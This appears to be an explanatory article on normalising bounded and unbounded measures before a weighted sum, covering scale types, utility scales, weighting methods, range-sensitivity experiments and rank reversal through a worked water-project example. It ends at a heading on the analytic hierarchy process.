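# Combining bounded and unbounded measures in a weighted sum: how to normalise them first

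## What goes wrong when scores on different scales are added?

A weighted sum combines several scores into one number. Someone comparing options first chooses the measures. A measure is any function that gives each option a number, such as its cost, the number of people it helps or one person's utility from it. They then multiply each number by a weight for that measure's importance, add the products and rank the options by their totals. Decision analysts use weighted sums to compare projects, and international organisations use them to build development indices. Economists and philosophers use them to aggregate the utilities of many people or the judgements of rival moral theories. Developers of language models use them to merge several training rewards.

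The same road can be recorded as 5 kilometres or 5,000 metres long. This choice of unit affects the total of a weighted sum and can change which option comes first. The effect is easiest to see when one measure is bounded and another is not. A bounded measure stays within a fixed interval. For example, the share of a forest still standing is always between 0 and 1. An unbounded measure lacks a highest value, a lowest value, or both. The number of people with a water supply has no highest value (the world's population limits it in practice, but that limit is too distant to help). If someone adds these two measures without rescaling them, the number of people can determine the ranking almost alone because its values differ by much larger numbers, a problem called swamping. The usual remedy is normalisation, which means rescaling the measures by a common rule before weighting and adding them.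 Several such rules exist, and they can produce different rankings.

### An example with three projects

Suppose a district council can pay for one of three water projects, each of which would clear some forest for a reservoir. The council compares them on two measures, the share of the forest kept standing and the number of people supplied with water, and gives both a weight of 1.

| Project | Forest kept standing | People supplied | Total, as they stand | Total, people in thousands | Total, after range normalisation |
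|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,000.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1,400 | 1,400.2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 1,200 | 1,200.6 | 1.8 | 1.071 |

Adding the raw numbers ranks B first, then C, then A, which is the order of the people column. The forest column contributes only the digit after the decimal point, and B would still rank first if it cleared all its forest.

If the council counts people in thousands instead, the order of the same projects reverses. A now scores 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, C scores 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 and B scores 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.6.

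Range normalisation gives a third answer, in which C wins although it is best on neither measure. It rescales each measure so that the worst value in a reference set of options, here the three projects, becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. Forest shares run from 0.2 to 0.9, so C's share becomes (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.571. Numbers of people run from 1,000 to 1,400, so C's number becomes (1,200 − 1,000) / 400 = 0.5. C's total is 1.071, while A and B each total 1, from a 1 on their good measure and a 0 on their bad one.

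The choice of unit alone can produce all three results. If one unit stands for *k* people, a project's total is its forest share plus its number of people divided by *k*. C keeps 0.4 more of the forest than B but supplies 200 fewer people, so C beats B when 0.4 is greater than 200/*k*, which means when *k* is above 500. A keeps 0.3 more of the forest than C and supplies 200 fewer people, so A beats C when *k* is above about 667. Units smaller than 500 people therefore make B the winner, units between 500 and about 667 make C the winner, and larger units make A the winner. Range normalisation has the same effect as a unit of about 571 people, because it treats 0.7 of the forest as worth 400 people. The council chose none of these rates. It said only that the two measures had equal weight, which means little until someone has fixed the units.

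### Why the differences matter more than the limits

It would be natural to blame the upper limit on the forest measure for its lack of influence in the first total. The limit is not the direct cause. Write *f* for the forest measure and *n* for the number of people, in whatever unit. Project *x* beats project *y* when

[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)] + [*n*(*x*) − *n*(*y*)] > 0.

The result depends only on the differences between the projects. If *x* is better on both measures, both brackets are positive and *x* scores higher whatever the units. If *x* is better on one and worse on the other, as in every pairing of A, B and C, the bracket that is larger in size determines which project scores higher. When people are counted individually, the largest forest difference is 0.7 and the smallest difference in people is 200. In these units the entire forest adds only as much to the score as one person,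 so forest can determine the ranking only between projects that supply exactly the same number of people.

The size of the values themselves doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose a million people in the district already have water, and an official adds them to every project's figure. With people counted in thousands, the totals become 1,001.9 for A, 1,001.8 for C and 1,001.6 for B. The people figures are now far larger than a forest share of 0.9, but A still wins by the same margin.

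So an unbounded measure that hardly varies between projects doesn't dominate the sum. If all three projects supplied 1,200 people, the forest measure alone would decide the ranking. It would also do so if the council counted people in millions, since the projects would then differ by at most 0.0004 on that measure. A bounded measure can also dominate. If the forest covers 50,000 hectares and the council records hectares kept standing, the measure is still bounded, between 0 and 50,000, but A now scores 45,000, B 10,000 and C 30,000. Adding the people, counted singly, gives 46,000 for A, 31,200 for C and 11,400 for B, so the number of people supplied hardly affects the comparison.

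The limit matters when new options arrive. With people counted in thousands, the forest score can add at most 1, the equivalent of 1,000 people. A fourth project that cleared the whole forest and supplied 5,000 people would score 5.0 against A's 1.9. A unit that balances the two measures over today's options may therefore fail to balance them over later ones, and with a bigger unit the same problem appears at a larger number of people. Multiplying a measure by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change whether it is bounded. The council can use this kind of rescaling to make both measures run from 0 to 1 over a fixed list of projects, but not over every project that might be proposed.

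### Scale types and meaningful statements

The standard vocabulary for describing how freely a scale's unit can be changed comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and its members could not agree even on what measurement was. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed while still serving their purpose.

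| Scale type | Permitted change | Examples | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | the order of the values |
| Interval | multiply by a positive number, add a constant | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, calendar dates | the order, and how differences compare in size |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive number | length, weight | all of these, and the ratio of one value to another |

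He also defined a fourth type, the nominal scale, in which numbers serve only as labels, like those on football shirts. The change permitted for an interval scale is called a positive affine transformation, a term that is important in discussing utility. It changes only the unit and the zero.

This classification provides a test of whether a statement with numbers in it is about the world or about somebody's choice of scale. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, called such a statement empirically meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every appropriate transformation. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, point out that 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40, but the same two temperatures in Celsius are 26.67 and 4.44, and 26.67 is not twice 4.44.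 "Twice as hot" is meaningless on these scales. A meaningful statement can still be false. For example, the claim that someone weighs a thousand times what they weighed a year ago is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

Where a statement involves several scales, Roberts and colleagues require it to survive changes made to each scale independently. A ranking by a sum fails that requirement, and the proof is short. Multiply the forest measure by *a* and the people measure by *b*, both positive, and add any constants you like. The constants cancel when one project's total is subtracted from another's, so *x* now beats *y* when

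*a*[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)] + *b*[*n*(*x*) − *n*(*y*)] > 0.

If *a* equals *b*, dividing by it gives back the original condition, so the ranking is unchanged. If *a* and *b* differ and the brackets have opposite signs, *a* and *b* can be chosen to produce either ranking. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the ratio between the two measures' units, but never on their zeros.

Roberts and colleagues illustrate the point with the body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. If one person's index is higher than another's, it stays higher in any units, because changing the units multiplies both indices by the same amount. If doctors added weight to height instead, the comparison would depend on the units. In kilograms and metres, a person who weighs 70 kilograms and is 1.60 metres tall has a higher sum than one who weighs 65 kilograms and is 1.90 metres tall, 71.6 against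 66.9. In pounds and centimetres, the second person has the higher sum, about 333 against 314.

Adding ordinal values is unsafe even when they share one scale, because the numbers record only an order. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order of the outcomes but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison. A council therefore cannot safely put a worst-to-best ranking of projects into a sum.

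Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using scale types in the design of statistical software and complain that the types do not reflect decades of progress in data analysis. The algebra above holds whether or not they are right, because it assumes only that two units can change separately.

Counts raise a further difficulty, though. Stevens treated counting as the most basic ratio scale, but Roberts and colleagues treat a count as an absolute scale, which permits no change at all. A share of a forest has no unit to change either. On their classification, then, the first total for the three projects passes the test, and "B has the highest sum" is a meaningful statement. It is still a bad reason to build B, because nothing about forests or water makes a whole forest worth one person's water supply.

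Roberts and colleagues distinguish meaningful statements from useful ones, and their main example is a case of swamping. Early indices of air pollution added up the mass of each pollutant emitted. All the masses shared a unit, so comparisons were meaningful, and carbon monoxide made up more than half of all air pollution. But a given mass of carbon monoxide does far less harm than the same mass of nitrogen dioxide. American health standards of the time allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide over 24 hours and only 330 of nitrogen dioxide. An index called Pindex divided each mass by the allowed level before adding, which made a unit of nitrogen dioxide count for about 24 times as much as a unit of carbon monoxide. Carbon monoxide then ranked last, at just over 2 per cent of the total.

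So adding scores in a shared unit can still mislead if the unit is the wrong one for the decision. Outside knowledge about harm solved this problem only partly for the pollution index. Pindex gives five pollutants at 20 per cent of their tolerated levels the same score as a single pollutant at 100 per cent, and Roberts and colleagues doubt that those are equally bad.

### Utilities built from lotteries

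We can at least ask toxicologists about a common unit for pollutants, but it is much less clear where a common unit for utility could come from, because of how utility numbers arise.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent someone's preferences. Asking people to rank outcomes yields only an ordinal scale. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, saw that asking about gambles reveals more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can arbitrarily give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and vary the odds until the traveller has no preference. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4, because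 the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If we had started with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been 4. The second set of numbers is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1, and both represent the traveller's preferences equally well.

The method also works for outcomes beyond the two starting points. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the rule for an outcome better than the one with utility 1. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and a lottery that gives some dream destination with probability *x* and Amsterdam otherwise. The dream destination then has utility 1/*x*, so a probability of one half gives a utility of 2, and a probability of one in a thousand gives 1,000. Such a utility function has no upper limit only if, for any chance above zero, however small, some outcome is so good that the traveller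 would give up a certain Cardiff for that chance of it, at the risk of ending up in Amsterdam.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers of this kind exist whenever a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if they like one lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, they like the first at least as much as the third.
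- Continuity: for any three lotteries in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

Many people violate one of these conditions, independence, in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, and no function of this type fits their answers. For people who satisfy all four conditions, their preferences determine the function "up to a positive affine transformation" (*Game Theory*, 2013), so a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is an interval scale, like Celsius.

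This is precise enough for one person's decisions, because changing the unit and the zero never alters which lottery has the higher expected utility. It is not precise enough for adding two people's utilities. Suppose a second traveller has the same preferences as the first, including the indifference at 3/4, and there is one ticket to Cardiff and one to Bangkok. If both utility functions run from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff, the total is 1.75 whoever gets which ticket. If the second traveller's utilities are multiplied by 10, which the theorem allows, sending the first traveller to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok gives 1 + 7.5 = 8.5, and the reverse gives 0.75 + 10 = 10.75. The total is then higher when the second traveller gets Cardiff. If the first traveller's utilities are multiplied by 10 instead, the total is higher when the first traveller gets Cardiff.

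Asking more questions about lotteries won't show which multiplier is right. One of the two may love Cardiff while the other merely thinks it the least bad option, and they would still give the same answer to every question about every gamble. Anyone who adds their utilities needs another source for the common unit.

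## What does a weight mean once the measures have been rescaled?

Range normalisation divides every difference on a measure by that measure's range *r*, its best value minus its worst. A weight of *w* on the rescaled measure therefore has the same effect as a weight of *w*/*r* on the raw one. The council's ranges are 0.7 for forest and 400 for people, so a weight of 1 on each rescaled measure is equivalent to a raw weight of 1/0.7 (1.429) on the whole forest and 1/400 (0.0025) on each person.

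Dividing one raw weight by the other gives the implied exchange rate, the amount of one measure that makes up for losing one unit of another. Here that is the same 571 or so people for the whole forest as before, which comes to about 5.7 people per percentage point. In general, with *f* for forest and *n* for people,

people per whole forest = (*w*<sub>f</sub> / *w*<sub>n</sub>) × (*r*<sub>n</sub> / *r*<sub>f</sub>).

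A council that announces equal weights has settled only the first ratio. The second depends on which projects happen to be on the list.

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove the general point for indices that rank countries. If a country loses one unit of one variable in a weighted sum, the amount of another it must gain to keep the same total is always the ratio of the two weights. This ratio doesn't depend on how much of either variable the country has, so a country with hardly any forest can make up for losing a unit of it with the same gain in another variable as a country covered in forest. Index builders usually use weights to mean importance. Munda and Nardo cite OECD advice from 2003 to give more weight to the components that seem more significant. They reply that a variable's importance doesn't depend on its units, but its weight in a sum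 has to change with its units and range.

Normalising doesn't remove this dependence. Suppose that in a sustainability index a loss of one percentage point of protected species should offset a gain of 100 million euros of GDP. If the index divides each country's GDP by that of the leading country, 100,000 million euros in Munda and Nardo's example, the gain becomes 0.001. In a country of a million people, the same gain is 100 euros a head, which becomes about 0.003 if the index instead divides GDP per head by the highest value, 32,000 euros. The two versions therefore need different weights to express the same trade-off. Munda and Nardo conclude that people who want weights to express importance should compare options pair by pair instead of adding up weighted scores. With only two measures, though, the one with the larger weight would then decide every comparison.

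### When normalisation changes nothing

Suppose the council decides that a percentage point of forest is worth 8 people, so the whole forest is worth 800. It can give the raw forest measure a weight of 800 and each person a weight of 1. A then scores 720 + 1,000 = 1,720, C scores 1,680 and B scores 1,560.

If the council prefers normalised measures, it multiplies each raw weight by its measure's range, which gives 800 × 0.7 = 560 for forest and 400 for people. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are 0.583 and 0.417. A now scores 0.583, C 0.542 and B 0.417. The gaps between the projects' scores are all 960 times smaller than before, so the ranking is the same. The same correction works for any other positive affine transformation, including division by a measure of spread.

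So the choice between linear rescalings matters only when someone sets the weights first, without looking at the ranges. For example, if a council's charter requires nature and public health to count equally, the rescaling its staff choose will set an exchange rate between the two that the charter doesn't specify.

### When is adding justified at all?

Finding the right rate helps only if a single rate can describe what the council cares about. Decision analysts usually work with an additive value model. It gives an option *x* the value

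*v*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *w*<sub>N</sub>*v*<sub>N</sub>(*x*<sub>N</sub>),

where each *v*<sub>i</sub> turns a raw score into a value between 0 and 1. Range normalisation is the special case in which every *v*<sub>i</sub> is a straight line, so that the 1,400th person supplied adds as much as the 1,001st. To test this, the council can look for the halfway number of people. It is the number for which the council would give up as much forest to get there from 1,000 as to go on from there to 1,400. If the answer is 1,200, a straight line will do. If it is 1,100, the line should rise steeply at first and then flatten.

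*Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) states two conditions for adding the values. The first, mutual preferential independence, requires that preferences between options that differ on only some measures do not depend on the levels of the other measures. Suppose the council also counted private wells. The condition fails if the council would trade 10 points of forest for 100 more people in a district without wells, but not in a district with many. The second, difference independence, requires that a change in one measure, such as from 20 to 90 per cent of the forest, matters equally whatever the levels of the others.

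With only two measures, preferential independence requires little except that more forest and more people are always better, so difference independence is the harder condition to meet. It would fail here if the forest filtered the reservoir's water, because each hectare would then matter more when more people drank that water. No choice of weights can fix this, because the sum has no term for the interaction between the two measures.

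Sun and colleagues tested whether people's preferences were additive in an experiment on choosing flats. A participant first adjusted two flats that differed in two respects, say rent and commuting distance, until they seemed equally good. The researchers then improved the third attribute, distance to the shops, by the same amount in both flats and asked whether they still seemed equally good. If the participant said no, an additive model could not represent their preferences.

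### Asking for the exchange rate

*On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) describes the steps of two standard methods for obtaining weights that take the measures' ranges into account.

Swing weighting starts from an imaginary option that is as bad as possible on every measure. For the council, this is a project that keeps 20 per cent of the forest and supplies 1,000 people. The analyst asks which single measure the council would most like to move to its best level. Suppose the councillors choose to raise the forest from 20 to 90 per cent. That swing gets 100 points, and they judge the other swing, from 1,000 to 1,400 people, to be worth 80. Dividing each score by the total of 180 gives weights of 0.556 and 0.444. The implied exchange rate is (100/80) × (400/0.7), or about 714 people for the whole forest. With these weights, A ranks first,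 scoring 0.556 to C's 0.540.

Trade-off weighting derives the weights from two projects that the councillors judge equally good, rather than from points. The analyst describes one project with 20 per cent of the forest and 1,400 people, and another with 1,000 people, and asks how much forest the second would need to be as good as the first. If the councillors answer 76 per cent, then moving from 20 to 76 per cent is worth the same as the full swing in people. That move covers 0.56/0.7, or 0.8, of the forest range, so the weight on people is 0.8 times the weight on forest, as before. The analyst has to know beforehand which swing matters more, because otherwise the answer may fall outside the range. If the councillors had held the forest at 90 per cent in the second project and adjusted the people in the first, they would have needed 1,500 people, which is above the maximum of 1,400.

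Council members may disagree about the weights. In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) have each person distribute 100 points over the swings, ask those with unusual answers to explain them, and repeat the vote until the group agrees on an order. Members then vote again within that order, and the analyst averages their weights. If disagreement remains, the analyst checks whether it would change the choice.

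These answers are less reliable than they look, because they depend partly on how the question is asked. Sun and colleagues compared two ways of asking 336 people trade-off questions. When participants adjusted the most important attribute to match the others, the average weights were 0.592 for the most important attribute, 0.272 for the middle one and 0.135 for the least important. When they adjusted the other attributes to match the least important one, the averages were 0.553, 0.331 and 0.116. The ratio between the top two fell from about 2.2 to 1.7. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, in which people start at the worst level and don't move far enough from it. A council that stopped at 70 per cent of the forest instead of 76 would have set its rate at 800 people instead of 714.

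In a study by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 407 people compared jobs they had chosen themselves, using five weighting methods. All five methods ranked the same job first for 69 per cent of the participants. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute much of the disagreement in weights to people's habit of answering with a small set of numbers, such as multiples of ten.

### Do people adjust weights to ranges?

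Suppose a new design for B would supply 1,800 people, which doubles the range of the people measure to 800. If the councillors' values have not changed, the full swing in people should now be worth 160 points against 100 for forest, and the weight on people should rise from 0.444 to 0.615. The exchange rate formula shows why: if one measure's range doubles, its weight must double relative to the others to keep the rate constant.

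Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, tested whether people make this correction. Psychology students weighted six attributes of flats and six of sites for gas plants, then weighted them again after the range of one attribute had changed. Their instructions were to take ranges into account. Of 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction and one was correct. Students did little better on a much simpler problem, with three cars described by fuel economy and weight. The experimenters told them that fuel economy counted twice as much as weight, then doubled every car's miles per gallon, so the ratio should have become four to one. In a group of 34 students, 24 said that nothing should change and five gave the right answer.

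However, the errors in the students' weights in the first experiment changed which option scored best in only three of the 40 cases.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, introduced a range sensitivity index to measure the size of the shortfall. Write each weight as odds, meaning the weight divided by the sum of all the others. The index is then

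(odds after the change − odds before) / (correct odds after the change − odds before).

The index is 1 for a full correction and 0 for none. In the council's case, the odds on people start at 0.8 and should rise to 1.6. If the councillors moved only to equal weights, with odds of 1, the index would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Von Nitzsch and Weber compared direct judgements of relative importance with weights inferred by regression. People adjusted both too little, especially the direct judgements. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) lists their index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

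How people are asked for weights makes a large difference to how much those weights respond to an attribute's range. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested direct importance weights, swing weights and trade-off weights in two experiments. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes one task, in which people weighed a starting salary between $25,000 and $35,000 against holidays that ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. The wider range should have doubled the weight on holidays relative to salary, but that weight didn't rise when people simply rated importance. Monat reports index values for Fischer's work of 0.12 for direct weights, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation is that people attend to ranges to the extent that a question makes them compare differences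 on one attribute with differences on another. He also found that trade-off questions gave the top attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, extended the comparison to the popular analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare attributes two at a time and say how much more important one is, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Lin tried a "bottom-up" version that might have made people notice the ranges. Its weights and direct ratio weights were still significantly less sensitive to the ranges than swing and trade-off weights. Lin warns that setting weights and scoring scales separately can make the final ranking arbitrary.

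Baron treats insensitivity to ranges as part of a wider insensitivity to quantity. In a British study that he cites, people would pay only about 20 per cent more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. In his own experiment, 53 people said how much they would pay to save travelling time when buying a CD player or a television. On average, they would pay about $16 to save an hour when buying a $90 CD player, and about $29 when buying a $270 television. An hour shouldn't be worth more because the purchase is expensive. If answers like these are typical, people may have no single exchange rate for the analyst to uncover, and the analyst has to show them their inconsistencies and ask them to settle on a rate.

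### Fixed scales instead of the range of the options

Monat draws a different conclusion from the same experiments. He argues that if people cannot adjust their weights to the ranges, analysts should leave the weights alone and change the scales. He calls a scale local if it runs between the worst and best values among the options, as in range normalisation. A global scale runs between values that the decision-maker would call terrible and excellent, whether or not any option reaches them.

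His main example is a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each.

| Car | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance (0–10) | Style (0–10) | Total on local scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 | 3.0 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 | 4.1 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 7.0 |

Monat prints the Accord's total as 0.3, but his scores and weights give 3.0. The Cavalier wins because a saving of $200 gets the full ten points for price. At this rate, three points of performance are worth less than $29. On a global price scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the three prices score 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, and the Accord wins. Monat leaves performance and style on their local scales in this calculation and alters the weights slightly, but the Accord still wins with all four attributes on global scales and the original weights, scoring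 5.5 against 5.0 for the Saturn and 4.9 for the Cavalier.

A defender of local scales can reply that the buyer used the wrong weights, because someone who had thought about a $200 swing in price wouldn't have given price a weight of 0.7. Monat accepts this in principle but objects that people correct their weights too little. He calculates that with an index of 0.62, the value Fischer found for swing weighting, the Cavalier would still score higher, by 5.07 to 4.94.

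Monat then tried both approaches on 42 students and staff at his university, using similar cars priced at about $23,000. With global scales and importance weights, the Accord came first and the Saturn ranked above the Cavalier for everyone. With local scales and swing weights, the Accord still came first for 41 of the 42, but the Cavalier ranked above the Saturn for six, which Monat counts as errors. In a similar test with televisions, about 23 per cent made the corresponding mistake. In another with electric guitars, the two approaches gave nearly the same results.

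This is weaker evidence than it looks. The Saturn cost $100 more than the Cavalier and offered one more mile per gallon and one more point of style. A person could reasonably prefer to keep the $100. The global scales also made the expected answer almost unavoidable. On the typical scales that Monat reports, $100 is worth 0.08 points, against 0.56 for the mile per gallon and 1 for the point of style. If fuel economy and style had equal weights, the Cavalier would have come out ahead only if price had more than about 20 times the weight of either.

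Someone also has to choose the ends of a global scale, and that choice sets the exchange rate just as the list of options did. Monat gives the example of a shopper buying a dozen eggs. Her experience might suggest prices from 80 cents to $3.50, while the most extreme prices she can imagine might be 10 cents and $10. With the same importance weight, a dollar counts nearly four times as much on the narrower scale. Monat suggests that people already have a scale in mind when they call one thing twice as important as another, and that the analyst should find out what it is. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had proposed something similar in 1978. But Monat calls the idea a hypothesis that still needs testing, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive" range were no better than others. Monat objects that they never asked people for their global extremes.

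A clear advantage of fixed scales is that the exchange rate stays the same when the list of options changes. An analyst can keep this advantage without relying on importance weights by asking swing questions over the fixed range. This doesn't count the range twice, although Monat suspects it would. A weight of *w* on a range of *r* gives the right rate only if the person had that same *r* in mind when choosing *w*. But wide swings are harder to imagine, and a straight line is less likely to fit them.

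The council would also have trouble rescaling its unbounded measure, because no value is an obvious choice for excellent. Suppose it leaves forest on a scale from 0 to 1, treats 5,000 people as excellent and zero as terrible, and calls the two measures equally important. The projects now differ by up to 0.7 on forest but by at most 0.08 on people. A scores 1.10, C 0.84 and B 0.48, the same order as on forest alone. Forest, which had almost no effect on the raw sum, now decides the ranking, and the whole forest counts as much as 5,000 people. If the council had chosen 20,000 as excellent, it would count as much as 20,000 people.

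## What follows from rescaling each measure between its worst and best value?

Range normalisation spares the council from deciding what counts as excellent, because the options themselves supply the ends of the scale. If *x* is an option's value on some measure, its score is

(*x* − worst) / (best − worst),

where "worst" and "best" are the extreme values in the reference set. The formula also handles measures on which less is better, such as cost. If projects cost between 2 and 6 million euros, one that costs 3 million scores (3 − 6) / (2 − 6) = 0.75.

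Some related rules leave out the subtraction. They divide each value by the largest value in the set, by the sum of all the values, or by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the length of the list if one treats it as a vector. With equal weights, the council's three projects get these totals:

| Rule | A | B | C | People worth the whole forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalisation | 1 | 1 | 1.071 | 571 |
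| Divide by the maximum | 1.714 | 1.222 | 1.524 | 1,556 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.807 | 0.507 | 0.686 | 2,118 |
| Divide by the vector length | 1.295 | 0.849 | 1.118 | 1,907 |

C wins under range normalisation and A wins under the other three rules. Range normalisation divides the people measure by its range of 400. The other rules divide by numbers that grow with the values, and these are large for people because every project supplies at least 1,000. Dividing by the maximum, for example, shrinks the gap between A and B to 0.286 on people but only to 0.778 on forest.

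The three division rules preserve ratios. B supplies 1.4 times as many people as A, so its score on people is 1.4 times A's. Range normalisation loses this ratio because it gives B a score of 1 and A a score of 0. All four rules preserve the relative sizes of differences on a measure, so C stays halfway between A and B on people.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) normalises average years of schooling in 23 countries in several ways. The United States had the most, with 12 years, and Singapore and Slovenia had the fewest, with 7.1. The United States scores 1 whether we divide by the best value or use range normalisation, but Singapore scores 0.59 under the first method and 0 under the second. Range normalisation therefore widens the gap between the top and bottom countries from 0.41 to 1, which gives schooling about 2.4 times as much influence for the same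 weight.

Keeping ratios is useful only if the measure has a true zero. If the official from the earlier example adds the million people who already have water to every project's figure, the maximum becomes 1,001,400. Dividing by it makes the whole forest worth about 1.1 million people, while range normalisation still gives 571. The OECD handbook shows the same problem in an index of temperature and humidity for two imaginary countries. The index divides each value by the higher of the two countries' values. From one year to the next, one country's index rises very slightly if temperatures are in Celsius and falls very slightly if they are in Fahrenheit. Range normalisation would give the same answer on both scales.

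### Which options should set the ends?

It is easiest to take the best and worst values from the options at hand, since the council needs nothing beyond its own table. But a score then has meaning only within that list. Index builders face this problem whenever they publish a new edition. If they take the best and worst values from each year separately, a country can improve and still lose points because the leader improved more. If they take them from a base year, later scores can exceed 1. The OECD warns that if they take them from all the years so far, new data can move the extremes and force them to recalculate the old scores.

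The council could instead take the worst and best values from all projects that might ever arise. New proposals would then not change those values, because the range would already cover them. This is easy for forest, since the share must lie between 0 and 1. The number of people has no such limit. If the council set a maximum high enough to cover every possibility, the ranking would depend almost entirely on forest, as it did when the council treated 5,000 people as excellent.

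Fixed end points, like those of Monat's global scales, keep the trade-off between measures constant, and the Human Development Index uses them. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, gives the example of a committee that admits students to a business degree. New applications can change the order of the existing ones if the committee scores applications relative to one another, but not if it marks each against set standards.

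However, an index may have no consistent basis for its end points. Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024), in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, examined the Environmental Performance Index, which ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators. Some of its end points are the values of the best and worst countries, while others are percentiles, theoretical limits or global targets. An indicator whose end points lie far beyond any country's value uses only part of its scale, and so has less influence than its weight suggests. If the end points are too close together, some values fall outside them, and the index builder must either allow scores above 1 or cap them at 1.

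### How a bad project can change the winner

Suppose an engineer adds project E, which would keep 20 per cent of the forest and supply 200 people. It is no better than any other project on either measure, so nobody would choose it. But adding it widens the range of the people measure from 400 to 1,200. A's score for supplying 1,000 people rises from 0 to (1,000 − 200) / 1,200 = 0.667, and C's score for supplying 1,200 people rises from 0.5 to 0.833. A gains twice as much as C and now ranks above it.

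| Project | Original list | With E added | With F added instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.667 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.222 |
| C | 1.071 | 1.405 | 1.167 |
| Added project | – | 0 | 0 |
| People worth the whole forest | 571 | 1,714 | 444 |

The last column replaces E with project F, which would clear the whole forest and supply 1,000 people. F is also no better than any other project on either measure, but it widens the forest range from 0.7 to 0.9 and makes B the winner. Someone who can add hopeless projects to the list can therefore get any of the three original projects chosen. E is worse than it needs to be to put A first. Any project that kept 20 per cent of the forest and supplied fewer than about 933 people would have had the same effect.

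The council kept its weights fixed when the range tripled. As the exchange rate formula implies, also tripling the weight on people would have kept C in first place.

E violates a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 version, adding options to a list cannot turn an option that was not the best into the best. Zalkind (2008), in *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*, quotes their example of a reasonable exception. A man in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak. He would order steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he doesn't trust this one and chooses salmon. The waiter then tells him they also have snails and frog's legs. He detests both, but he switches to steak because, in his experience, only good restaurants serve such things.

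The diner learned something about the steak. Luce and Raiffa therefore applied their principle only where a new option provides no information about the old ones. Zalkind extends this into a test for reversals in general. A change in the order of two original options is unjustified if the decision-maker had the chance to revise every judgement and revised none. Schoner adds that a justified reversal remains when the new option is withdrawn. The diner would still want steak if the kitchen ran out of frog's legs. The council's reversal fails both tests, because E provides no information about A or C, and C wins again once E is withdrawn.

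If we divide by the maximum, adding E or F doesn't change the other projects' scores, because neither raises the maximum of any measure. But a losing project can still change them by raising a maximum. For example, adding a project that supplied 5,000 people would raise the value of the whole forest from 1,556 people supplied to 5,556, even if that project lost.

### The dispute over the analytic hierarchy process

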